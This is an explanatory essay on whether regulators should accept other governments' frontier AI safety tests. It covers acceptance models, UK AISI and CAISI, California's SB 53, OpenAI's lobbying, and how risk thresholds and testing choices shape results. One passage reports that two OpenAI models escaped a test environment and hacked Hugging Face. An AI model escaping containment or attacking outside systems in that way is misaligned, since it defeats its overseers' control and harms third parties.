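# Objections to accepting another government's AI safety tests, and the replies

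## What it means for one government to accept another's AI tests

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack. Several governments now evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers release these models across borders, but few governments have the staff, computing power and access to test them well. So a regulator may want to use another government's test results. The testing government is the one whose body ran the evaluation, and the accepting regulator is the authority elsewhere that decides what to do with the result. For a US state, the testing government can be a foreign country or the federal government.

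Regulators of medicines, aircraft, banks and consumer products have used one another's inspections and approvals for decades, and most of the terms in the AI debate come from those regulators. Government testing of frontier AI dates only from November 2023, when the UK set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) presents it as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety.

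### Five steps from a test to a legal consequence

An AI safety evaluation has five steps, and a regulator can accept another government's work on some of them while doing the rest itself.

Testers first choose what to test. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, models that act autonomously, and the strength of developers' safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A regulator that worries mainly about manipulation will learn very little from a clean result on hacking. Within each area, testers then choose which path to harm to examine. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, their prompts should imitate a novice, because a test built around an expert would measure something else.

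Next, someone runs the test. Two competent bodies can test the same model and get different results, because much depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A model that fails a task when asked once may succeed with internet access and a second try. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of effort: automated tests that take a few days, a standard tier of one to two weeks with some manual work, and an elevated tier of several weeks with expert attackers and sometimes trials on human volunteers. It warned that the automated tier gives low confidence that testers have seen the model's most advanced abilities, and it admitted to having "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out models' full abilities in general.

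The third step is to report a result. Testers compare a model's score with that of a human expert, a layperson or another model, and this choice of baseline affects how alarming the score looks. They also decide how much to reveal, since a full account of a biological weapons test could be dangerous.

The next step is to judge the results against a risk threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a regulator requires action. A score on a set of hacking challenges can't be judged this way until somebody has said how high is too high. The AI Security Institute said that it eventually aimed to have a set of evaluations for each threshold and to state in advance which results would count as crossing it, and that it had begun this work.

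Last, a law or an authority sets the legal consequence. The developer may have to add safeguards, delay a release or pay a fine, or nothing may happen. Running a test is mostly technical work, but deciding how much risk is tolerable and what the law should do about it is political. Most of the difficulty in accepting another government's tests comes from these political decisions.

### Four degrees of acceptance

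"Accepting" a test can mean at least four things, which differ in how far the accepting regulator relies on the testing government's work.

| Degree of acceptance | What the accepting regulator takes from the testing government | What it still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | A reported result, as background | All five steps, if it wants a decision |
| Accepting test data | The choice of test, the running of it and the reported result | Judges the result against its own threshold and sets the consequence |
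| Reliance | The data, and also weight for the other authority's assessment | Makes its own decision and answers for it |
| Mutual recognition | The result or approval, as meeting its own requirement | Applies the consequence that its law attaches |

Suppose British testers find that a new model can break into a simulated company network without help. If the two sides only share information, an EU official reads the finding and perhaps looks at the model more closely. If the EU accepts the test data, its officials treat the measurement as though their own staff had made it, then decide for themselves whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. Under reliance, the officials also give weight to the British view of how serious the finding is, but they can disagree with it and still make the decision themselves. Under mutual recognition, each side treats the other's results or approvals as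 meeting its own requirements, so an approval in London would be enough in Brussels, and vice versa.

Data and judgement are less separate than they look in the table. A regulator that accepts only test data also accepts someone else's decision about which dangers to look for and how hard to look. But the differences between the kinds of acceptance still matter, because an objection that defeats mutual recognition may not rule out reliance, and hardly anyone objects to governments sharing information.

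### Who tests and who regulates

UK AISI tests frontier models, often before their release, but has no legal power to make a company hand one over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on developers' goodwill, and they describe its access as having come under threat. Some of that threat came from the US government. In October 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give the institute new models before release, but had since withdrawn the request.

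The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established the former US AI Safety Institute under that name in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published evaluations carry the older name. It too works through voluntary agreements, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reported in ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, a narrower list than UK AISI gave for its first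 year.

Two further facts about CAISI could affect whether a foreign regulator wants its results. Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the EU might be accepting tests from a body whose job includes resisting some of what the EU does. Its staff were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), whose headline mentions concerns about the center's independence. These facts give a regulator that accepts CAISI's results a reason to ask how the center reached them, though they don't show that any particular test was unsound.

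A wider federal scheme is also voluntary. In June 2026 an executive order asked companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

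The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares its functions with those of UK AISI. Both bodies develop evaluation tools and monitor new risks, but only the AI Office supervises how companies apply the rules and investigates possible infringements. The AI Office can also test models itself, but as of March 2025 it had not yet carried out a technical evaluation, while UK AISI had evaluated 16 models.

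US states pass AI laws but have little capacity to test models themselves. A state that wants to know what a model can do has to ask the developer, hire an outside evaluator, or use findings from CAISI or a foreign institute. The leading example of state legislation is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

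Acceptance is attractive because UK AISI and CAISI have the testing experience but cannot compel anyone to act on their findings, while the EU and the states can impose legal consequences but have less evidence of their own to base them on.

### Tests that end without a verdict

Mutual recognition in other fields usually means accepting a verdict, such as that a factory passed inspection or that an aircraft part is approved. UK AISI was not meant to issue verdicts. The UK government wrote in the founding document that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any particular system as "safe", and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Under the document's definitions, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment.

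One reason was that the government did not want the institute to determine regulation. Another was that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to show that safeguards work, as the founding document concedes. The AI Security Institute later called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a system is safe.

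UK AISI carries an evaluation through the first three steps of the chain and does research on the fourth, but it attaches no legal consequence to the results. CAISI is in much the same position, because nothing in its voluntary agreements or in the 2026 executive order makes a release depend on its approval. A regulator looking for a British or American "pass" to recognise would therefore often find a description of what the model did, with caveats.

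Another government can still recognise UK AISI's tests, even though the institute declines to judge whether a model is safe. If a law requires only that a model undergo independent testing before release, for example, a UK AISI evaluation could satisfy it. But a regulator that must decide whether a model's risk is acceptable cannot take that answer from the institute's report.

### What governments have agreed so far

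As of early December 2026, there is no binding agreement on the public record under which governments accept each other's frontier model tests. Some partial precedents exist, but nearly all are limited to sharing information or working side by side.

The oldest such agreement is a 2024 memorandum between the US and the UK. The two governments agreed to align their scientific approaches, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. In July 2026 the two governments' AI institutes jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But a joint test is not really a case of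 acceptance, because neither side has to trust a result it did not help to produce. In this case, neither institute had the power to restrict the model afterwards either.

The UK and Canada renewed a similar partnership in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentions sharing information and "exploring" coordinated evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods would make one government's results easier for another to use, but they do not oblige any government to use those results.

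Political statements have been somewhat more ambitious. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the president of the European Commission called for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards and access for all regions to "trusted evaluation". In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), they also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, observed that the US, China and the UK had not signed. The call therefore lacked the US and the UK, the two governments whose tests the EU would be most likely to accept.

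The UK signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies adopted on 9 November. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. They also want a common framework for evaluating frontier models. But the declaration refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. This wording allows a country to recognise foreign standards but does not require it to. Neither the US nor the European Commission signed.

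Recognition in the strict sense appears mostly as a suggestion. Thurnherr and colleagues include "mutually recognise evaluation results" in a table of ideas for the AI Office and UK AISI. The table also suggests duplicating the interpretation of results where methods are uncertain, and tailoring risk thresholds to domestic priorities and risk tolerance. A regulator could combine these ideas by accepting another government's measurements while applying its own risk threshold.

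The dispute is therefore about proposals. There is as yet no known case in which accepting another government's test let an unsafe frontier model through, or brought a model to the public sooner with no loss of safety, so much of the evidence has to come from medicines, aviation, finance and product safety. Three objections recur. A regulator that accepts a foreign judgement may lose control over how much risk its own public bears, with nobody at home accountable for the decision. It may be unable to see how the testers worked, and so unable to tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test was weak. And if several governments' tests count equally, developers may take their models to the most lenient tester.

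## The case for relying on another government's tests

Proponents of acceptance first point to a shortage of skilled testers. Governments that want to evaluate frontier models compete for engineers with the companies that build those models, and the companies have far more money. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the UK institute, which opened an office in San Francisco to be closer to the people it hoped to hire. If every regulator insists on its own tests, they will all bid for the same few experts, and many will end up with teams too small to do the work well. Such a regulator might protect its public better by relying on a good foreign test than by running a poor one of its own.

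### Speed and secrecy

Repeated testing also takes time. Suppose five regulators each want a three-week test of a new model. If they test one after another, the developer waits fifteen weeks. If they all test at once, the wait falls to three weeks, but it takes five teams. If one regulator tests and the other four accept the result, it takes three weeks and one team. So acceptance saves staff in either case, but it saves time only if the regulators would otherwise have tested one after another.

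Delay can make people less safe as well as cost money, because a model that is good at finding security flaws in software can also help defenders fix them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made a similar argument in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). He wanted the best testers to evaluate the most capable models, and he wanted trusted defenders to get those models soon enough to stay ahead of attackers.

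The argument from secrecy applies mainly to tests for weapons and hacking risks. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers need dangerous knowledge. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that some of these evaluations may be open only to government bodies authorized to handle sensitive information. Each additional government that repeats such a test needs the same knowledge and access to an unreleased model, which increases the risk that either will leak.

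But acceptance reduces this exposure only if the accepting regulator does not receive the details. If British testers send their full records to Brussels and Sacramento, the secrets are exposed there too. The need for secrecy is therefore a reason to accept the testing government's short conclusion without asking for the data behind it.

### The Oxford brief's four levels of engagement

If governments accept one another's work, they can also specialise. Thurnherr and colleagues considered how this might work for the AI Office and UK AISI in a March 2025 brief for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sorting the two bodies' shared tasks into four levels of engagement, each suited to different conditions.

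| Level | What the two bodies do | When it suits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Work on one problem together | The matter is urgent or too big for one body, and not very sensitive | Run joint tests after release; recognise each other's evaluation results |
| Coordination | Adapt their work to each other's | Their skills complement each other and security risks are low | Agree on who evaluates which systems |
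| Communication | Inform each other, without expecting a change of course | Both gain from shared evidence | Share evaluation tools and interpretations |
| Separation | Act alone | Information is sensitive, joint work costs too much, or priorities differ | Run tests that need sensitive information; set their own risk thresholds |

The brief lists mutual recognition of results as an option but does not make a full case for it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the two bodies could align their methods for measuring risk, so that each could recognise the other's measurements while keeping its own risk thresholds.

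Their proposal for specialisation goes further than exchanging information. UK AISI might lead on new testing methods and frontier capabilities, while the AI Office worked on standard evaluation frameworks and fitting them into regulation. They single out the institute's progress in testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They think this work could help both the AI Office and developers that have to show compliance with the AI Act, in which case British results would serve as evidence under EU law.

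Thurnherr and colleagues also say that specialisation fails if one side's political priorities shape its results, or if its tools are relevant only at home, because the other side is then at a significant disadvantage. An EU regulator would have to consider this before leaving a whole field of testing to CAISI, whose mandate includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation.

Weapons tests pose a further difficulty. UK AISI's expertise in them makes it an obvious specialist, but the brief recommends keeping evaluations that involve sensitive information separate. Thurnherr and colleagues propose a partial solution of aligning the less sensitive parts of such tests and keeping the rest apart. How much a foreign regulator could learn from those parts would depend on the test.

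Some proponents would share thresholds too. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers a group of the EU and ten countries, including the UK and the US. It gives safety thresholds as an example of a standard that would suit this group, because like-minded governments have similar values and appetites for risk. Where that is true, a regulator gives up little by adopting a common threshold. However, the paper rates the group's legitimacy as low because so few countries would take part.

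### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI made this case to California on 11 August 2025, while the state's legislature was considering SB 53. Its letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer either signed a parallel framework, such as the EU Code of Practice, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The Code guides developers in complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to evaluations by CAISI, so it was on course to qualify by both routes.

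Lehane's main reason was capacity. He wrote that national frameworks could support the kind of safety reviews and testing "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He concluded that a state serious about safety should encourage developers to work with the agencies best equipped for the most advanced reviews. OpenAI (2025) added that early-stage companies often cannot absorb the burden of rules designed for large ones.

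A good argument for relying on federal tests is that it could give developers a reason to take part in them. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements and has little to offer developers in return for access, but a state can offer relief from its own rules. If that relief persuaded more developers to submit their models to federal experts, California might learn more about dangerous capabilities than it could by requiring a separate process.

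The letter's proposal, however, would have given credit for signing or agreeing, not for passing a test. A developer could have qualified before CAISI had examined any model. It could also have kept its credit after a test with alarming results, since the proposal did not require it to fix anything or tell California what the testers had found. Signing the Code commits a developer to a set of practices but does not produce a test result. The essay *The Safe Harbor Trap* called the request an attempt at regulatory arbitrage, meaning an effort to choose the weaker regulator.

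In March 2025 OpenAI had proposed an earlier version of the bargain, tied more closely to testing. Companies that voluntarily worked with the federal institute to review their models should, it proposed, be protected from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane said part of the incentive should be not having to "go through the state stuff", according to Insurance Journal (2025). The federal government would have granted that relief, whereas in August OpenAI asked the state to grant it.

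### What the capacity argument supports

If Lehane was right that no state can run the most demanding tests, California can get the results only if someone else runs them. That is a strong argument for accepting test data, but not for letting someone else decide how much risk Californians have to bear. A legislature can decide without a security clearance that a model able to break into a power company's network unaided must have stronger safeguards before release.

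Proponents can reply that raw results mean little to a regulator without experts to interpret them. This is a reason to rely on the testers' interpretation, and also to borrow experts. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the AI Office and UK AISI could jointly fund researchers who work in both offices, and *AI Safety Institutes* mentions secondments and shared technical tools.

Shared staff and tools would help the EU more than they would help a US state. The AI Office has legal powers to obtain access to models, so with enough experts it could run many of the tests itself. SB 53 gives California no such power to demand a model for testing, and visiting experts could do little without access to the model. The case for accepting outside data is therefore stronger for a state.

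A shortage of experts is not enough to justify accepting another government's verdict. Proponents must also show either that the testing government tolerates about as much risk as the accepting regulator, or that its data are too sensitive to share. The second argument is better, because if the details of a bioweapons test cannot leave a classified facility, a state may be able to get only the conclusion. Even then, federal testers could report whether a model had crossed a threshold that California had chosen, if they were willing to test for it.

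OpenAI itself later proposed a federal system without binding verdicts. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and allow it to recommend safeguards, but not to approve or block a launch. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded. A state could make good use of those findings, but it would have no federal approval to recognise.

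The blueprint also casts doubt on how much capacity CAISI had. OpenAI listed what the center still needed before it could take on major new duties, including permanent legal authority, enough funding, faster hiring and access to classified computing. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, developers could release their models without penalty, and a state that relied on CAISI might receive no result. CAISI could still be far better equipped than any state, but in 2025 part of that advantage was only planned.

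The capacity argument was also weak as a reply to SB 53 because the bill did not ask California to test anything. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes a "very light-touch" bill built on transparency. Large developers would publish their own methods for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments, and frontier developers would report serious incidents. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. A CAISI evaluation could duplicate some of a developer's own risk assessment, but it could not replace an incident report or protect a whistleblower.

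### California's answer and OpenAI's change of position

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 without the general exemption that OpenAI had requested. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but following those standards does not release them from the duties the state imposes. The California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact comprehensive AI policy.

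Governor Newsom accepted part of the argument against duplication. SB-53 lets the state recognise certain federal rules for reporting critical incidents. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he added that if national standards came to match or exceed the law's protections, California would need to align with them so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He made recognition depend on the strength of the federal standards rather than on what a developer had signed, as OpenAI had wanted.

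OpenAI did not support California's SB 53 until after the governor had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By June 2026 the company was describing SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the foundation for federal legislation, which it said should then override state laws on the same risks. In July two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules.

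The following month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The legislative session was in its last days, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to make the changes.

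OpenAI had changed its position on state regulation much more than its position on who should do the testing. In July 2026 Lehane still wrote that states should not conduct highly technical reviews, and that federal experts with access to classified systems could do them better. In September he repeated in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that OpenAI preferred Congress to require independent technical assessments. But because Congress had not acted, he endorsed SB 813, a California bill to set up a system of independent assessors in the state.

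Newsom has since signed Sen. Jerry McNerney's bill. According to McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary framework for Independent Verification Organizations, which must show that they have suitable expertise and are independent of the developers they assess. The law lets California draw on outside experts without deferring to another government. But private assessors may be unable to run tests that depend on classified information, and the state would still need federal help with those.

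## The objection that regulators would lose control of risk thresholds

The objection about risk thresholds runs as follows:

1. How much risk a public should bear is a political choice.
2. A pass or a fail contains that choice, because somebody had to decide how much risk was too much.
3. A regulator that treats another government's pass as meeting its own requirement takes over the choice along with the result.

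The regulator would therefore lose control of its risk threshold even if the foreign testers were honest and skilled. This argument applies only when the regulator accepts the testers' verdicts.

Critics have made parts of this argument about AI, though mostly not about foreign governments. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argued that AI safety involves taking positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena was criticizing developers, who make most of these choices today, but the reasoning applies equally to a foreign institute. Thurnherr and colleagues came closer when they suggested that the AI Office and UK AISI fit their thresholds to domestic priorities. The whole argument is familiar from trade law, where the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets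 each member choose its own level of protection. A member has to accept a foreign measure as equivalent only if the exporting country shows that the measure reaches that level.

### What the law counts as a serious risk

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act doesn't specify how many deaths or euros of damage make an impact significant. The Code of Practice adds four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

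The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) uses a narrower term, "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and only three kinds of model behaviour count, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists. The definition excludes some risks, such as those from information the public could already find elsewhere in similar form.

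New York and Illinois have copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned New York's RAISE Act with the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical" to the other two. One difference is that New York counts a model's escape from control only where it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

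| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Legal term | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Size of harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Kinds of harm | Broad, including harm to fundamental rights; the Code names weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from control |
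| Computing power used in training | Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model is covered | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who sets the threshold for a particular model | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but outside all three state laws. A model that was very good at manipulating voters could be a systemic risk under EU law without being a catastrophic risk under California law. A tester therefore could not answer both legal questions just by calling a model "safe".

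The American numbers also support the premise that thresholds are political. An early California Assembly analysis of SB 53 put the figure at more than 100 people, and a later one put it at more than 50. In New York, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which began at 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text almost word for word with California's, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. The final version did not include the bar on release.

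The three states agree on how large a harm has to be, but none of them has specified how probable it must be to count as "foreseeable and material". Their regulators could therefore share a definition and still apply different thresholds. Officials in New York could read the phrase as one chance in ten, for example, and officials in Illinois as one in a hundred.

At present the states leave this judgement to companies. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and California's law works the same way. None of the three laws lets officials block a model because they consider it too dangerous. A state that adopted a federal or British threshold would therefore replace a company's threshold, not its own, which might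 well be an improvement. The objection is stronger as a warning about future state laws. Governor JB Pritzker presented SB 315 as a choice Illinois had made because Congress would not act ("Illinois has chosen our path", in the Daily Herald), and a state that later wrote its own release threshold would presumably want to keep it.

The EU now has more regulatory power to lose. Martino Lena notes that the Commission has been able to request corrective measures since 2 August 2026, and under the Act these can include restricting or withdrawing a model. Developers still propose their own criteria for acceptable risk under the Code, but the AI Office can reject their justification. It would give up that power if it had to accept a pass from another government's test.

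### How two careful regulators can disagree about the same evidence

A simple decision rule shows how much can depend on the threshold. Suppose a regulator must either release a model or block it, and after testing the model has a probability p of being dangerous. Let D be the loss from blocking a safe model, such as medical research that nobody does or software flaws that nobody fixes. Let H be the loss from releasing a dangerous one.

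If the regulator blocks, it loses D only when the model was in fact safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p)D. If it releases, its expected loss is pH. Blocking is better when pH is larger than (1 − p)D, which is the same as saying

p > D / (D + H).

The right-hand side is the cut-off. A regulator that considers a wrongful release 9 times as bad as a wrongful block has a cut-off of 1/10, or 10%. One that considers it 99 times as bad has a cut-off of 1/100, or 1%. Suppose a test leaves a 5% probability that the model is dangerous.

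| H compared with D | Cut-off | Expected loss from release | Expected loss from blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 0.45D | 0.95D | Release |
| 99 times | 1% | 4.95D | 0.95D | Block |

Neither regulator has made a mistake, and they agree completely about the evidence. But if the cautious regulator had to accept the tolerant regulator's pass, its expected loss would be 4.95D instead of the 0.95D it could have had.

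However, a regulator loses control by accepting a pass only if the testing government tolerates more risk than the regulator does, or if nobody knows how much risk the testing government tolerates. The third premise is therefore too broad. A pass from the cautious regulator means that the probability is at most 1%, which satisfies a regulator whose cut-off is 10%. The cautious regulator cannot rely on the tolerant regulator's passes, but it can rely on the tolerant regulator's fails, because any probability above 10% is also above 1%.

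Regulators can also ask for safeguards, but different values still lead to different decisions. Suppose a safeguard adds a loss of 0.2D and cuts the probability of harm from 5% to 1%. The tolerant regulator's expected loss falls to 0.29D, so it should require the safeguard and allow the release. The cautious regulator's expected loss is 1.19D, which is still worse than the 0.95D from blocking the release.

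A good reply to this objection is that AI harms cross borders. If a model is on sale in the United States, criminals can use it against a hospital in Lyon even if the EU blocks it. A regulator should count in H only the harm that its own block would prevent. If nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway, the cautious regulator's H falls from 99D to 9.9D and its cut-off rises to about 9%, so at 5% it too should release. Control over a threshold therefore matters less to a small jurisdiction than the objection suggests, though it matters more to the EU, because a developer may change a model everywhere rather than give up the European market.

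### Accepting the data and keeping the decision

The main reply to the objection is that a regulator can take the 5% from abroad and apply its own cut-off. Chemicals regulators have done something like this since 1981, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data for their own safety assessments, so a company does not have to repeat an animal study for each market. The decision does not require members to accept one another's conclusions about whether a chemical is safe enough to sell.

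Pesticide regulation shows that two governments can accept the same test result and still set different limits. Suppose a study in rats finds no harmful effect at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Regulators commonly divide this figure by 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, which gives a limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. American law adds a further factor of ten to protect infants and children, unless reliable data support a different margin. That extra factor would lower the limit to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram.

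Medicines regulators have a looser arrangement. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on good reliance practices lets an authority give significant weight to another authority's assessment, but the authority remains responsible and accountable for its own decision. The guidance uses a separate term, "recognition", for accepting the other authority's decision.

Both models come from outside AI, and they answer the objection as stated because neither requires a regulator to accept another government's decision that a system passed. In practice, reliance may protect a threshold less well than data acceptance does. An understaffed office that follows a foreign assessment every time still has a threshold formally but doesn't apply it, which also raises the question of whether the law lets it delegate the decision.

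### The choices inside a test

The reply assumes that producing the data requires no value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make such judgements, because how much evidence they should demand before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. A government that accepts foreign data but makes its own decision is applying Jeffrey's answer. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the claim that it is 5%, and had to decide when the evidence for that claim was good enough.

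Even the chemicals system has this problem. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Heather Douglas described rat liver slides from a dioxin study. Pathologists examined the slides in 1978, others re-examined them in 1980 and 1990, and their tumour counts differed. A pathologist who feared missing a cancer had reason to count more borderline slides as tumours than one who feared a false alarm.

AI testers face similar borderline cases. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, reasoning that a model that declines a dangerous task may still be able to do it. A model that completed 40 out of 100 tasks and refused another 20 would score 60% by this method, but 40% if testers counted only completed tasks. OpenAI's method could overstate what a model can do, while counting only completed tasks could miss a danger. The choice of method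 depends on which error is worse, as does the cut-off in the decision rule.

Rules for when to stop testing have the same effect. When the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it gave the model a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving when the budget ran out, and the institute expected further improvement with a larger one. A tester with less money or patience would have reported weaker performance. If a short test leaves the probability of danger at 5% and a longer one would have raised it to 12%, even the tolerant regulator will allow the release of a model it would have blocked after the longer test.

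Governments also choose which dangers to look for, and their choices change. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, so the new name alone is little evidence that its tests changed. But the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and an EU official who wanted evidence about discrimination could no longer expect the institute to prioritise it.

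The American change went further. Announcing the creation of CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Carvao (2025) read the announcement as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. According to NIST, the center's mission includes working against foreign regulation, studying "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

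CAISI's mission has singled out the same dangers for testing since 2025, through a second change of name. Manipulation, which the EU Code requires developers to assess, is not among them. An EU regulator that took all its data from CAISI might keep full control of its threshold for manipulation but have no test results to compare with it.

This reply works better for findings of danger than for clean results, because a finding of danger depends less on the testers' values. If testers get a model to complete a dangerous task, the model can do it under those conditions, whatever the testers hoped to find. If they fail, the model may be incapable, or the testers may have stopped early, prompted it badly or been looking for something else. A regulator can therefore accept alarming results fairly safely, as long as it also learns the test conditions. When it accepts reassuring results, it also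 accepts the testers' priorities, even if the testers never explicitly passed the model.

### What the Zero Energy test leaves for regulators to decide

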